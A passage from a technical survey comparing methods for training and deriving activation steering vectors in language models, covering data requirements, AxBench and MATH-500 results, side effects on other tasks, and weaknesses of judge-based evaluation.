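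MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the original 45.9% at strengths of 1 and −1. This is reassuring only for mild steering, because some of the most striking example answers used a strength of 2, which the MMLU test did not cover. Cao and colleagues also report that their vector gave a wider range of control than LoRA trained on the same kind of pairs, but they trained the vector for 20 passes through the data and LoRA for two.

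The persona vectors also worked on Vicuna-7B and on a Chinese version of Llama 2, both fine-tuned from Llama 2 models. A developer with several fine-tuned versions of the same model may need to train the vectors only once.

### RePS and YaPO

Reference-free preference steering (RePS), a 2025 method by Wu and others, also trains in both directions. It is "reference-free" because its loss does not compare the steered model with the unsteered one. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used AxBench to test how much RePS's preference pairs add. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 72 instructions per concept, one with the concept and one without. On three models, RePS scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher than the same kind of vector trained only on the answers with the concept.

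The rejected answers probably help in the same way that matched pairs help a difference of means. An example answer about carrots is also a fluent answer in the style of GPT-4o-mini, so training on it alone rewards the vector for making either the topic or the style more likely. If the rejected answer has the same style, the two answers differ only in whether they are about carrots.

Preference training also helps some larger edits, but not reliably. According to the AxBench scores that Heyman and Vandeputte collected, the RePS loss raised LoRA's score from 0.641 to 0.793 on Gemma-2-2B but only from 0.602 to 0.631 on Gemma-2-9B. LoReFT's score rose on the smaller model and fell slightly on the larger one.

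Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, apply BiPO's loss to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The encoder Enc turns an activation h into features, and the decoder Dec turns them back. The edit is

h′ = Dec( ReLU( Enc(h) + dλv ) ) + [ h − Dec(Enc(h)) ]

where v has one entry per feature, λ is the steering strength, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The last bracket adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so a v of zero leaves the activation unchanged. Bounhar and colleagues hoped that separate features would make it easier to distinguish similar behaviours, such as the customs of countries that share a language.

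The dataset covers 15 cultural settings in five language groups, with answers generated by Google's Gemini. Each question has one version that names the country and another in which the model must infer it from dialect and context. The table gives average results for Gemma-2-2B on a mix of both versions. SAS is an untrained method that averages sparse autoencoder features. A judge rated the open answers from 0 to 10.

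| Method | Portuguese, multiple choice | Portuguese, open answers | Arabic, multiple choice | Arabic, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.1% | 5.49 | 19.3% | 3.00 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 41.0% | 2.60 | 20.0% | 2.10 |
| SAS | 39.4% | 5.45 | 22.7% | 2.93 |
| BiPO | 28.9% | 5.87 | 22.5% | 3.10 |
| YaPO | 41.7% | 5.62 | 25.0% | 3.27 |

In Portuguese, steering with a difference of means did almost as well as YaPO on multiple choice but cut the rating of open answers by more than half. Both trained methods improved the open answers. Testing only on multiple choice would therefore have shown almost no benefit from training.

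Working with sparse features made training faster. YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. But BiPO produced better Portuguese answers, so a lower training loss did not always mean better steering. On a separate set of tasks that included power-seeking and hallucination, Contrastive Activation Addition had the highest average, 1.90, against 1.76 for YaPO and 1.68 for BiPO. Bounhar and colleagues add that Contrastive Activation Addition's results depended heavily on choosing the steering strength well.

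YaPO also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model and layer it steers. Google has published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, but for many other models a developer would have to train one first. Bounhar and colleagues call the method reference-free, although the loss printed in their paper uses the unsteered model's probabilities.

### Training on example answers alone

ReFT-r1, the best one-direction method in AxBench, learns a direction that makes the 72 example answers more likely, and it needs no rejected answers. According to Heyman and Vandeputte, during training it applies that direction only where the activations already express the concept.

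In AxBench, ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543, while a plain vector trained on the same answers scored almost zero. Work by Bao and colleagues suggests that the plain vector did badly because of the steering strength. A vector trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers varied the strength during training and chose the best one for each concept afterwards, a plain vector scored 0.663, slightly more than ReFT-r1 at the same layer.

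To avoid searching for a strength for every vector, Bao and colleagues train the strength α together with the direction v. Each training step then changes the edit by

Δ(αv) = (Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

When α is large, a small change in v has a big effect, and when v is large, so does a small change in α. If either changes too fast, training becomes unstable, and if it changes too slowly, it contributes nothing. Bao and colleagues analysed what happens as the number of activation entries, n, grows. They found that the product of the two learning rates should stay constant, so raising one requires lowering the other. They start the entries of v at around 1/√n and α at a multiple of √n. For Gemma-2-2B, n is 2,304, so the entries of v start at about 0.02 and α starts at a multiple of 48.

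The theory does not determine the exact multiples, and performance was very sensitive to them. A developer still has to search for good settings, but only once per model and layer rather than for each behaviour.

### Editing only four prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues also add the vector to fewer tokens. Their method, Prompt-Only Steering Vector, adds it to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt and to none that the model generates. This still affects later tokens, because they attend to the altered keys and values in the KV cache.

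Editing every prompt token made the concept appear more strongly than editing four tokens, but did more harm. On Gemma-2-9B, the best concept rating rose from 1.14 with four tokens edited to 1.41 with the whole prompt edited, while the best AxBench score fell from 0.92 to 0.71. The prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens.

The next table shows the full AxBench results. The Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, more than the models in most steering studies, but Bao and colleagues tested it on 100 concepts instead of 500.

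| Training data and edit | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Example answers, all tokens, strength chosen afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Example answers, all tokens, learned strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Example answers, four prompt tokens, learned strength | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Preference pairs, all tokens, strength chosen afterwards (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
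| Preference pairs, all tokens, learned strength | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preference pairs, four prompt tokens, learned strength | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Learning the steering strength worked about as well as choosing it by hand, or better, and editing fewer tokens always helped. Trained only on example answers, the four-token vector came close to RePS on Gemma-2-9B and beat it on the other two models. So better training can partly make up for missing preference data. On Gemma-2-9B, however, every vector did much worse than prompting.

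Side effects differed far more than one would expect from these scores. Bao and colleagues steered the models towards AxBench concepts while the models solved maths problems from a small version of GSM8K. For vectors trained on example answers, the table gives accuracy on these problems before the slash and the AxBench score of the same responses after it.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
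|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% / – | 93.0% / – | 97.0% / – |
| Prompting | 61.0% / 1.03 | 88.6% / 1.33 | 93.4% / 1.47 |
| Vector on all tokens | 10.7% / 0.66 | 8.6% / 0.64 | 6.6% / 0.75 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5% / 0.36 | 68.4% / 0.49 | 78.2% / 1.04 |

Vectors applied to all tokens almost destroyed the models' ability to do maths, lowering scores by 68 to 90 percentage points, while four-token vectors lowered them by 19 to 29 points. On the two Gemma models, the smaller loss may be partly due to weak steering, because the prompts were about 1,000 tokens long and four edited tokens had much less influence on the answer than in a short prompt. The Qwen result is more convincing because the four-token vector steered better than the all-token vector and also did less damage. In every model, prompting steered best and did the least damage to maths.

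Prompting did worst when the user's request told the model to avoid the concept. Vectors were harder to override than prompts, and those trained on preference pairs and applied at full strength to all tokens were the hardest. Weakening these vectors preserved more accuracy but made them easier to override. The four-token vectors offered a better trade-off between accuracy and resistance to being overridden, but did not eliminate it.

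### Learning from the model's own prompted answers

Since prompting works so well, an edit could be trained to copy its effect on the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte first have the model answer a question with a steering instruction in the prompt. They then run the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtract these activations from the first set, token by token, to measure the instruction's effect. The effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is applied with equal strength at every token.

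Their edit therefore sets its strength at each token:

h′ = h + α λ(h) z, with λ(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

The vector z is the direction of the edit, while w and b form a small classifier applied to the activation h. If w · h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.3 at the next, the edit adds 1.5 times αz at the first and nothing at the second. Training adjusts z, w and b to minimize the squared error between the edited activations and the prompted ones. Across all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the edit stores about 120,000 numbers, twice as many as a vector at every layer.

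The model being steered generates most of the training data. To train one personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined 20 questions with five instructions and sampled 10 answers for each combination, for a total of 1,000. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers and discarded any that were incoherent or lacked the trait. The method needs no human-written answers, but it does need a judge and instructions that elicit the trait.

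The table gives the average trait rating, out of 100, with each edit's strength set so that the model's outputs are as coherent as they are with prompting. The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to imitate, one layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
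| Trained to imitate, one layer, strength set per token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to imitate, all layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate, all layers, strength set per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Setting the steering strength separately for each token helped a great deal when the edit was at one layer. It made little difference with edits at every layer, and a constant strength did better on the smallest model. Later layers can apparently redistribute the effect of a constant edit, so most of the gain came from imitating the prompt at all layers together.

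On some models, the method follows precise formatting rules less often than prompting does. Without any instruction in the prompt, its best version followed 71.9% of such rules on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 85.7% for prompting. It was also 3.5 points behind on Phi-3-mini, but slightly ahead on Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B.

Heyman and Vandeputte give two reasons. First, training barely reduced the squared error for several kinds of instruction, which suggests that one direction per layer cannot reproduce the prompt's effect. In most of these cases, training on the probability of the answer worked better than imitation, because the edit could then produce the same answer without imitating the prompt's effect. Second, five of the 12 kinds of instruction contain a detail that varies. "Include two sections" and "include three sections" need different answers, but a single edit for "sections" cannot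 specify the number. With those five kinds excluded, the all-layer version trained on answer probability beat prompting on three of the four models.

### Turning a written description into an edit

A network that reads the description can take such details into account. HyperSteer (Sun et al., 2025) uses a modified copy of the whole language model to read the description and output one steering vector. Jin and colleagues list its AxBench scores on Gemma-2-2B as 0.742 for concepts from its training data and 0.608 for new ones.

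FLAS, by Jin and colleagues, does not produce a fixed vector. It learns a velocity u, which says in which direction and how fast an activation should move, given where it is now, the time t, and the description c:

dh/dt = u(h, t, c)

The activation follows this velocity from time 0 to time T. FLAS approximates the path in N = 3 straight steps:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) u(h_k, kT/N, c)

With the usual T = 2, each of the three steps covers 2/3 of a unit of time. If the velocity for one activation entry is 3 in the first step, 1.5 in the second and 0.6 in the third, the entry moves by 2, 1 and 0.4, or 3.4 in total. If the velocity u stayed constant, the activation h would become h + Tu, the same as adding an ordinary steering vector with strength T.

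The network that computes u is built like one transformer layer and has 97.6 million trained parameters on Gemma-2-2B. It attends to the encoded description and also takes earlier tokens into account. Jin and colleagues train it to make example answers more likely, as in ReFT-r1, but with a different concept in each example and a random T between 0.5 and 2. They also penalise it for producing velocities that point the same way for different concepts. Removing this penalty lowered the score on new concepts from 1.015 to 0.932.

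| Method | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS is far ahead on the smaller model, but its lead of 0.022 on the larger one is too small to show that it is better. Jin and colleagues tested 100 concepts, and on the 2B model they estimate that the choice of concepts alone can move the score by 0.038 either way. The comparison also relies on earlier papers for the other methods' scores, and AxBench never published its list of held-out concepts, so Jin and colleagues drew their own. FLAS was at a disadvantage in one respect, because it used the same T for every concept while most older methods used the strength that worked best for each.

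Adding a second step raised FLAS's score from 0.837 to 0.970, but ten steps did no better than three. Jin and colleagues argue from these results that good steering has to follow a curved path. But the one-step version already beat HyperSteer by more than 0.2, so most of FLAS's advantage over HyperSteer must come from something other than the extra steps, such as editing each token differently.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, also learn a velocity from descriptions but train it without looking at the model's output. They take an activation a₁ from a labelled text, draw random noise a₀, and pick a point on the line between them:

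a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t a₁

UniSteer's network learns to predict the direction from noise to activation, a₁ − a₀, given a point between the two and a description of the text. This technique, called flow matching, needs no backpropagation through the language model. To steer, UniSteer moves an activation part of the way back towards noise using a description of the current text, then forward again using a description of the wanted text. A strength of 0.3 moves the activation 30% of the way back.

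On a 10-concept subset of AxBench, UniSteer scored 0.36, 0.74 and 0.68 with three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, while LoReFT, trained separately for each concept, scored 0.42, 0.56 and 0.60. On prompts with ten constraints at once, UniSteer raised the share satisfied on Qwen2.5-7B only from 10.4% to 13.1%. The main comparisons include no prompting baseline beyond the benchmark's own instructions, and Shi and colleagues have not tested long answers, conversations or multi-step reasoning.

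### Where the supervision went

FLAS needs no examples for a new concept because it has already learned from about 16,000 others. Jin and colleagues trained five versions, on 9, 500, 1,900, 5,500 and 16,000 concepts, and tested each on the same new concepts. The score rose with every increase through the last one, to 16,000, and passed the score for prompting between 1,900 and 5,500.

The table sets out what each method needs and when.

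| Method | For each new behaviour | In advance |
|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 307 to 700 questions with opposing answers | – |
| RePS | 72 preference pairs | – |
| YaPO | Preference pairs | A sparse autoencoder |
| Four-token vector | 72 example answers or preference pairs | One search for training settings |
| Prompt imitation | Questions, working instructions and a judge | – |
| FLAS | A description | Example answers for 16,000 concepts |
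| UniSteer | A description | About 270,000 labelled texts |

Supplying this data in advance costs little when a language model writes it. At AxBench's rate of 0.8 cents for 72 answers, examples for 16,000 concepts would cost about 130 dollars. Most developers could not afford this approach if people had to write or check the answers. It therefore suits behaviours that a model can already demonstrate on request, which a prompt can usually produce too.

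Jin and colleagues train a separate network for each language model, so a developer who changes models has to repeat the training.

### One judge and one kind of data

GPT-4o-mini writes AxBench's training answers and also rates the results. A method trained on those answers can therefore learn what GPT-4o-mini rates as expressing a concept, while a prompted model gets no such training. The persona tests of prompt imitation have a similar weakness, because the same judges filtered the training answers and scored the final ones.

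AxBench does not rate whether answers are true, so an edit can gain points by making things up. This seems to have happened in an example that Jin and colleagues present as a success for FLAS. The concept was "numerical references or identifiers", and the question was why people can see more stars in the countryside than in the city. According to the FLAS answer, 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky and rural areas might show 75 stars. These figures look invented, but the answer scored 1.2. The prompted answer explained light pollution without numbers, so it did fail to produce the concept, and it scored 0.

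The test concepts for FLAS resemble its training concepts, because Jin and colleagues set aside 500 at random from a single pool of sparse autoencoder labels, all written in the same style. FLAS also reached 0.960 on Qwen3-4B, so the method works on another model family, but the concepts still came from Gemma. UniSteer's training data include part of the AxBench training set, and Shi and colleagues do not say that they removed the ten test concepts.

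FLAS did much more damage than a prompt in Yang and colleagues' broader evaluation. A stronger test of these generators would use descriptions written by people who had never seen the benchmark, and a judge that had no part in producing the training data.

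## Can steering do without human labels?

Researchers can build a steering edit without new human labels, but people or other models usually have to supply judgement later. They name a direction, choose its sign and strength, or decide whether the output is any good. Papers call such methods automatic, self-supervised or unsupervised, and these words blur four separate claims:

- Nobody writes the example texts by hand.
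- No person labels or ranks answers.
- The method needs no contrast between two kinds of text.
- Nobody states in advance what the edit should do.

The table shows what each approach needs before it has an edit to try.

| Approach | Handwritten text | Labels or ratings | Contrast | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing an answer key | None | The answer key | Right and wrong answers | Yes |
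| Clue lists for words | None | A language model filters them | Two clue lists | Yes |
| Persona vectors | None | A judge model rates answers | Opposed instructions | Yes |
| Two opposed words | The words and a template | None until someone sets the sign | Opposed phrases | Yes |
| Ranked answers | None | A ranking model, or the model itself | The model's own answers | Better answers in general |
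| Majority votes | None | None | The model's own answers | Correct answers |
| Vectors trained for a large effect | One prompt | None | None | None |
| Sparse autoencoder features | None | None | None | None |
| Sampled style axes | One prompt | None | None | None |

Only the last three approaches work without a stated target, and their results need the most interpretation afterwards.

### Reusing an answer key

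*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) removes the handwritten prompts but keeps the labels. The method runs a model on a multiple-choice dataset and checks its answers against the key. Suppose the model says the capital of France is London. In one version, the positive text is the question followed by "Paris", and the negative text is the same question followed by "London". The steering vector is the difference of means over all the questions the model got wrong. Another version contrasts the model's correct answers with its wrong answers to different questions.

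Cui and Chen tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 18 tasks. Accuracy rose by 10.1 percentage points on tests of social bias, by 5.2 on moral judgement, and by 34.8 on TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test. It did not reliably improve on science or law-school admission questions. A vector can apparently shift a model toward a different kind of answer more easily than it can supply missing knowledge.

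The method uses labels a second time to choose the layer and strength. It tests layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32, and keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on validation questions. The search doesn't measure any other ability. For sycophancy and TruthfulQA, the chosen strengths were so high that average MMLU accuracy fell by 21 and 13 points, respectively. With strengths capped at 5, the average loss for the two tasks was about 9 points. Cui and Chen recommend using a strength of about 1 and turning the vector off for unrelated work.

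A run on 4,000 questions takes about 100 seconds, so computation is less of an obstacle than finding a dataset whose answer key already expresses the wanted behaviour. The dataset can be small, because accuracy improved only moderately as the number of training questions rose from 12 to 2,400. The vectors also helped when Cui and Chen removed the answer options from the bias tests and had GPT-4o grade free-form answers, though accuracy was lower than with the options.

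### Letting a language model write the contrast

If no dataset exists, a language model can write one. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) does this for single words, using clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt has the model guess a word from the clues money, finance, teller and account, and the other uses money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep the topic the same, so the difference between the activations from the two prompts should mostly reflect the choice of word.

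For each of 15 target nouns, the program finds related words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and GPT-4o discards unsuitable ones. GPT-4o then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Four filters remove lists that

- give away the answer,
- fail a second check by GPT-4o,
- produce activations that a linear classifier cannot tell apart, or
- nearly duplicate another list.

About 130 pairs remain.

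Wang and colleagues tested the vectors on unfinished sentences, and GPT-4o rated each completion from 0 to 2 for the target word's meaning and for fluency. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline vector is the difference between the two words' input embeddings, so it requires no generated text.

| Sentence opening | Clue-list score | Rise in perplexity | Embedding score | Rise in perplexity |
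|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already suggests the target word | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Suggests the related word | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Suggests neither | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The middle row is a better test of steering than the top row, where the openings were chosen to lead to the target word anyway. Its score of 0.66 out of 2 indicates a partial shift. Averaging the vectors from five related words raised the score to 0.79. The averaged vector scored 0.59 on openings that suggested related words not used to build it.

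The same format worked for behaviour. A vector from sycophancy towards honesty scored 1.54 on prompts that invited flattery, compared with 1.24 for Contrastive Activation Addition and 0.39 without steering. It also made the model disagree with reasonable statements less often than that method did. But Wang and colleagues had to choose the related words "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep" by hand, and they switched off part of a filter because it removed useful clues such as "truthful". They also used the judge's scores to pick the layer and strength. GPT-4o therefore wrote the clues, filtered them, helped tune the vector and graded the result, although human raters agreed with its grades at 0.87 on a sample of 200.

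Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a character trait such as "playful". A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes their extraction as automatic, with a description of the trait as the only input. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposed instructions, a set of questions and a scoring guide.
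2. The model that will receive the vector answers every question under every instruction.
3. A judge model rates each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The program keeps answers to positive instructions that score at least 50, and answers to negative instructions that score at most 50.
4. The program computes the difference of means between the two groups.

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the instructions and 40 questions, and Llama-3.2-3B generated 10 × 40 = 400 answers for each trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Sonnet 4 also defines the trait and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters judges the answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) adds a second rating for coherence, with the same cut-off of 50, and avoids a layer search by steering about halfway through the model.

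Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces the instructions with a description of a character called Alex. The model then continues a text about what Alex would do in some situation.

Which model writes the instructions seems to matter little. According to *PERSONA* (2026), instructions from different model families all produced working vectors for Llama-3-8B, and larger writers helped only slightly. The judge's scoring guide also matters because it defines what counts as playful. Developers train most chat models partly on human feedback, so the method still relies indirectly on human judgement.

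If the model can't show the trait when instructed to, none of its answers will pass the filter as positive examples. If it can show the trait, a prompt may work better than the vector, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests.

### Training on two opposed words

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses gradient training but no example answers. A program creates 800 pairs of prompts by filling a template with one of two words, giving prompts such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", each followed by the same question. The prompts stop before the model's reply, so there are no completions for people to rate.

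Let d be the difference between the "honest" and "dishonest" activations in the unmodified model. Clark trains an adapter that has a setting of +1 or −1. At each setting the difference changes, by δ₊ and δ₋. The main loss depends on

a = cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d) × c

where c, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the change stays in directions relevant to the task. Training pushes a below zero. If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.6, their product is −0.48, so the two settings move the model in opposite directions, as intended. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the loss is high.

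Swapping the two cosines leaves the product unchanged, so the loss doesn't show which setting makes the model more honest. Clark uses a small validation set to find out.

Two further terms prevent useless solutions. One requires the model's preference between two answers to move in opposite directions at the two settings. The other limits how far next-token probabilities may shift, and sets that limit at each token to

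θ = 0.3 √(H + 0.1)

where H is the entropy, a measure of the unmodified model's uncertainty. When the model is certain, H is 0 and about 9% of the probability can move without a penalty. When H is 1, about 31% can.

Clark tested the adapter on moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. On Gemma-3-1B, it changed 29.9% of the answers that bore on honesty, and 1.9% changed in the wrong direction. Prompting the model to be honest or dishonest changed 10.0%, with 1.3% in the wrong direction, and a plain steering vector changed none. But the adapter also flipped 47.0% of answers to control questions, such as maths problems and favourite colours, compared with 13.4% for the prompts. The adapter still does better on Clark's combined score, with 31.2 against 4.5 for the simple prompts and 13.0 for a prompt written by GPT-4o-mini, though a user who cares about side effects might rank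 them differently.

The gain also depends on model size and luck. With default settings, the combined score was 5.5 on Gemma-3-4B, and some larger models needed a search for workable settings. Training takes about an hour on an A100 GPU for each pair of words, while computing a difference of means takes seconds. AntiPaSTO is a borderline case of activation steering because its adapter changes weight matrices.

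### Ranking the model's own answers

In *Self-Improving Model Steering*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present SIMS, a method that starts from prompts alone. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a ranker sorts them. An existing steering method then learns an edit that moves activations from those of the worse answers towards those of the better ones. The edited model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

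The main experiments use PairRM, a separate model trained to compare answers, although the paper describes the method as free of external supervision. Only a variant called SIMS-PR has the steered model rank its own answers, so it comes much closer to working without outside judgement. Neither version needs a person to label the training answers.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred Llama-3-8B's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length. The annotated baseline is the same steering method applied to an existing set of ranked answers.

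| Method | Answers up to 128 tokens | Answers up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.86% | 20.63% |
| Annotated rankings | 18.36% | 22.86% |
| SIMS with PairRM | 20.06% | 26.35% |
| SIMS-PR, own rankings | 20.42% (best of five rounds) | 26.91% |

Self-ranking worked as well as the outside ranker and slightly better than the annotated data. However, most of the gain came from the 128-token limit. SIMS with PairRM added 17.2 points under that limit, but 5.7 when the model could finish its answers. Even at 128 tokens, the win rate without the length adjustment rose only from 3.35% to 5.93%.

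Ranking the answers supplied useful information, since marking them as good or bad at random raised the adjusted win rate to only 6.03%. The model also has to write answers that differ in quality. A 1-billion-parameter version, whose answers were short and repetitive, gained almost nothing.

The method replaces human annotation with generated answers that are then ranked. SIMS with PairRM scored 11.02% with 1,000 prompts and 20.55% with 5,000, while annotated steering already scored above 18% with a small dataset. At ten answers per prompt and three rounds, 1,000 prompts require 30,000 answers, plus the rankings. The ranker also determines the steering target. Ranking for "better" answers may suit a general assistant, but someone who wants shorter or more formal answers has to specify that in the ranking prompt.

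### Voting on the correct answer

Questions with short, definite answers allow a simpler training signal. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) have Qwen2.5-7B answer each maths problem 32 to 64 times, and they treat the most common answer as correct. Each attempt gets a reward of +1 if it matches that answer and −1 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then trains one bias vector for each of the model's 28 layers, or 100,352 numbers in total (28 × 3,584).

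Suppose five of eight attempts end in 12 and three end in something else. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97, so the training signal is

(1 − 0.25) / 0.97 = 0.77 for each majority attempt, and

(−1 − 0.25) / 0.97 = −1.29 for each of the others.

Training makes 12 more likely whether or not 12 is right.

More votes help only if the correct answer is already the most likely one. If it leads the next most likely answer by a margin Δ, there are K possible answers and the model makes G independent attempts, then

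probability of a wrong pseudo-label ≤ (K − 1) e^(−GΔ²/2)

With four possible answers and a lead of 0.4, this limit is 23% for 32 attempts and 2% for 64. If the leading answer is wrong, more attempts make the wrong pseudo-label more certain.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. "Voting only" takes the most common of many attempts without any training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
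|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Voting only | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Bias vectors, pseudo-labels | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Bias vectors, true labels | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, pseudo-labels | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, true labels | 87.9% | 85.1% |

Bias vectors did no better when trained on true labels instead of pseudo-labels. They scored slightly higher with pseudo-labels, but the differences are close to the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that pseudo-labels are better. But full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B scored almost 11 points higher with true labels. The vectors may have had too little capacity to use the more accurate signal.

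These scores come from a model trained on the same 500 problems used to test it, though without their answers. Vakada and colleagues therefore applied the finished vectors to 4,500 other problems from the same collection, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9%. Most of the gain carried over, so memorising pseudo-labels for the test set can't fully explain it. Simple voting had also recovered most of the gain on Qwen2.5-7B, but it needs many attempts at every new question, while a model steered with the vectors needs only one.

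Vakada and colleagues also trained bias vectors for image and audio questions, and their checks show that a vote can reinforce a default answer or an answer format. On one test, the steered model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people. On another, part of the gain came from putting answers in a format that the grading program could read. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, so its maths gains may also come partly from formatting. On a visual logic test, training corrected 77 wrong answers and made 47 correct ones wrong.

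Training took 4.5 to 5 hours on one Nvidia GH200 GPU, about a sixteenth of the GPU time for full fine-tuning but far more than computing a difference of means. Each task also needed its own search for the learning rate and number of attempts, which normally requires labelled answers to show which settings work. Voting doesn't suit goals such as kindness or style, because two good answers rarely match word for word.

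### Finding directions before naming them

All the approaches so far begin with some idea of the goal. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes a method that looks for any vector with a large effect. The program adds a vector v at an early layer and measures how much the activations change at a later one. In a simple form, it looks for the v that maximises

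Σ_t ‖h_t(v) − h_t(0)‖², with the length ‖v‖ held fixed

where h_t(v) is the later activation at token t. The length has to stay fixed because a longer vector could otherwise win by size alone.

The idea is that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length is probably one that later layers use. Mack and Turner found that learned vectors of intermediate length could produce different but fluent text, while shorter ones did little and longer ones produced gibberish. Random vectors of the same intermediate length mostly led to rephrasings of the original answer or to no change. Different random starting points can lead to different learned vectors, and the program can also force new vectors to be at right angles to earlier ones.

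One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made the base version of Qwen-1.8B write out its reasoning, and accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. Other vectors made a larger model treat ambiguous questions as questions about a fantasy game. But in a run of 32 vectors, most only rephrased the original answer, and the write-up concentrates on four that did something interesting. Someone has to read the outputs, recognise a useful behaviour and test it on other prompts. The examples show that useful vectors exist, but not how often a search will find the behaviour a developer needs.

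A sparse autoencoder collects directions in advance. It approximates each activation as

h ≈ b + Σ_j f_j d_j

where b is a constant vector, d_j is the direction of feature j, and f_j is how active that feature is. The training text needs no labels, and any d_j can serve as a steering vector.

Choosing which feature j to steer with still requires labels. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, and Cui and Chen point out that people or frontier models must work out what each one represents. Wrong labels partly explain the low AxBench scores. Jørgensen and Hansen's better labels came from tags that Stack Exchange users assigned, so their improvement still relied on human annotation.

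Autoencoders also need a large collection of activations. Processing a billion tokens with Gemma-2-2B would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, as many as training ReFT-r1 for almost 8,000 behaviours. Training the autoencoder takes more. That much computation makes sense if many people share the result, as they can when a company publishes it. Mack and Turner's method needs only one or a few prompts, but it requires training new vectors for each problem.

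*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) finds directions for steering style without any training. The method has a model answer one prompt 30 times with some randomness and averages the model's activations over each answer. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these 30 averages differ most. A Llama model reads text steered both ways along each direction, gives the direction a name such as "formality", and decides which way is positive.

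To test whether the axes were useful, researchers asked eight people to list the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered axes matched a request. The axes covered an average of 43.6% of each person's requests, close to the 51.7% maximum possible with two axes per prompt. The matching was generous because it counted labels with similar meanings, such as "snarkiness" and "sarcasm". In a separate test, the axis names were rated mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time.

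Activations contributed information beyond the wording of the answers. The same analysis on text embeddings, which represent the meaning of finished text, reached only 38.4% precision and mainly picked up features such as length. But on DeepSeek-7B, precision with activations was only 35.3%, because the leading axes mostly reflected the structure of the answers.

Mallavarapu and Gu chose the steering strength by watching for repetitive or broken text. Their human raters judged whether the labels fit, not whether the answers remained correct or helpful. The method also finds only variation that the model already produces. If all 30 answers are equally polite, the method cannot find a politeness axis, and a developer who wants to control politeness needs a prompt or a contrast that names it.
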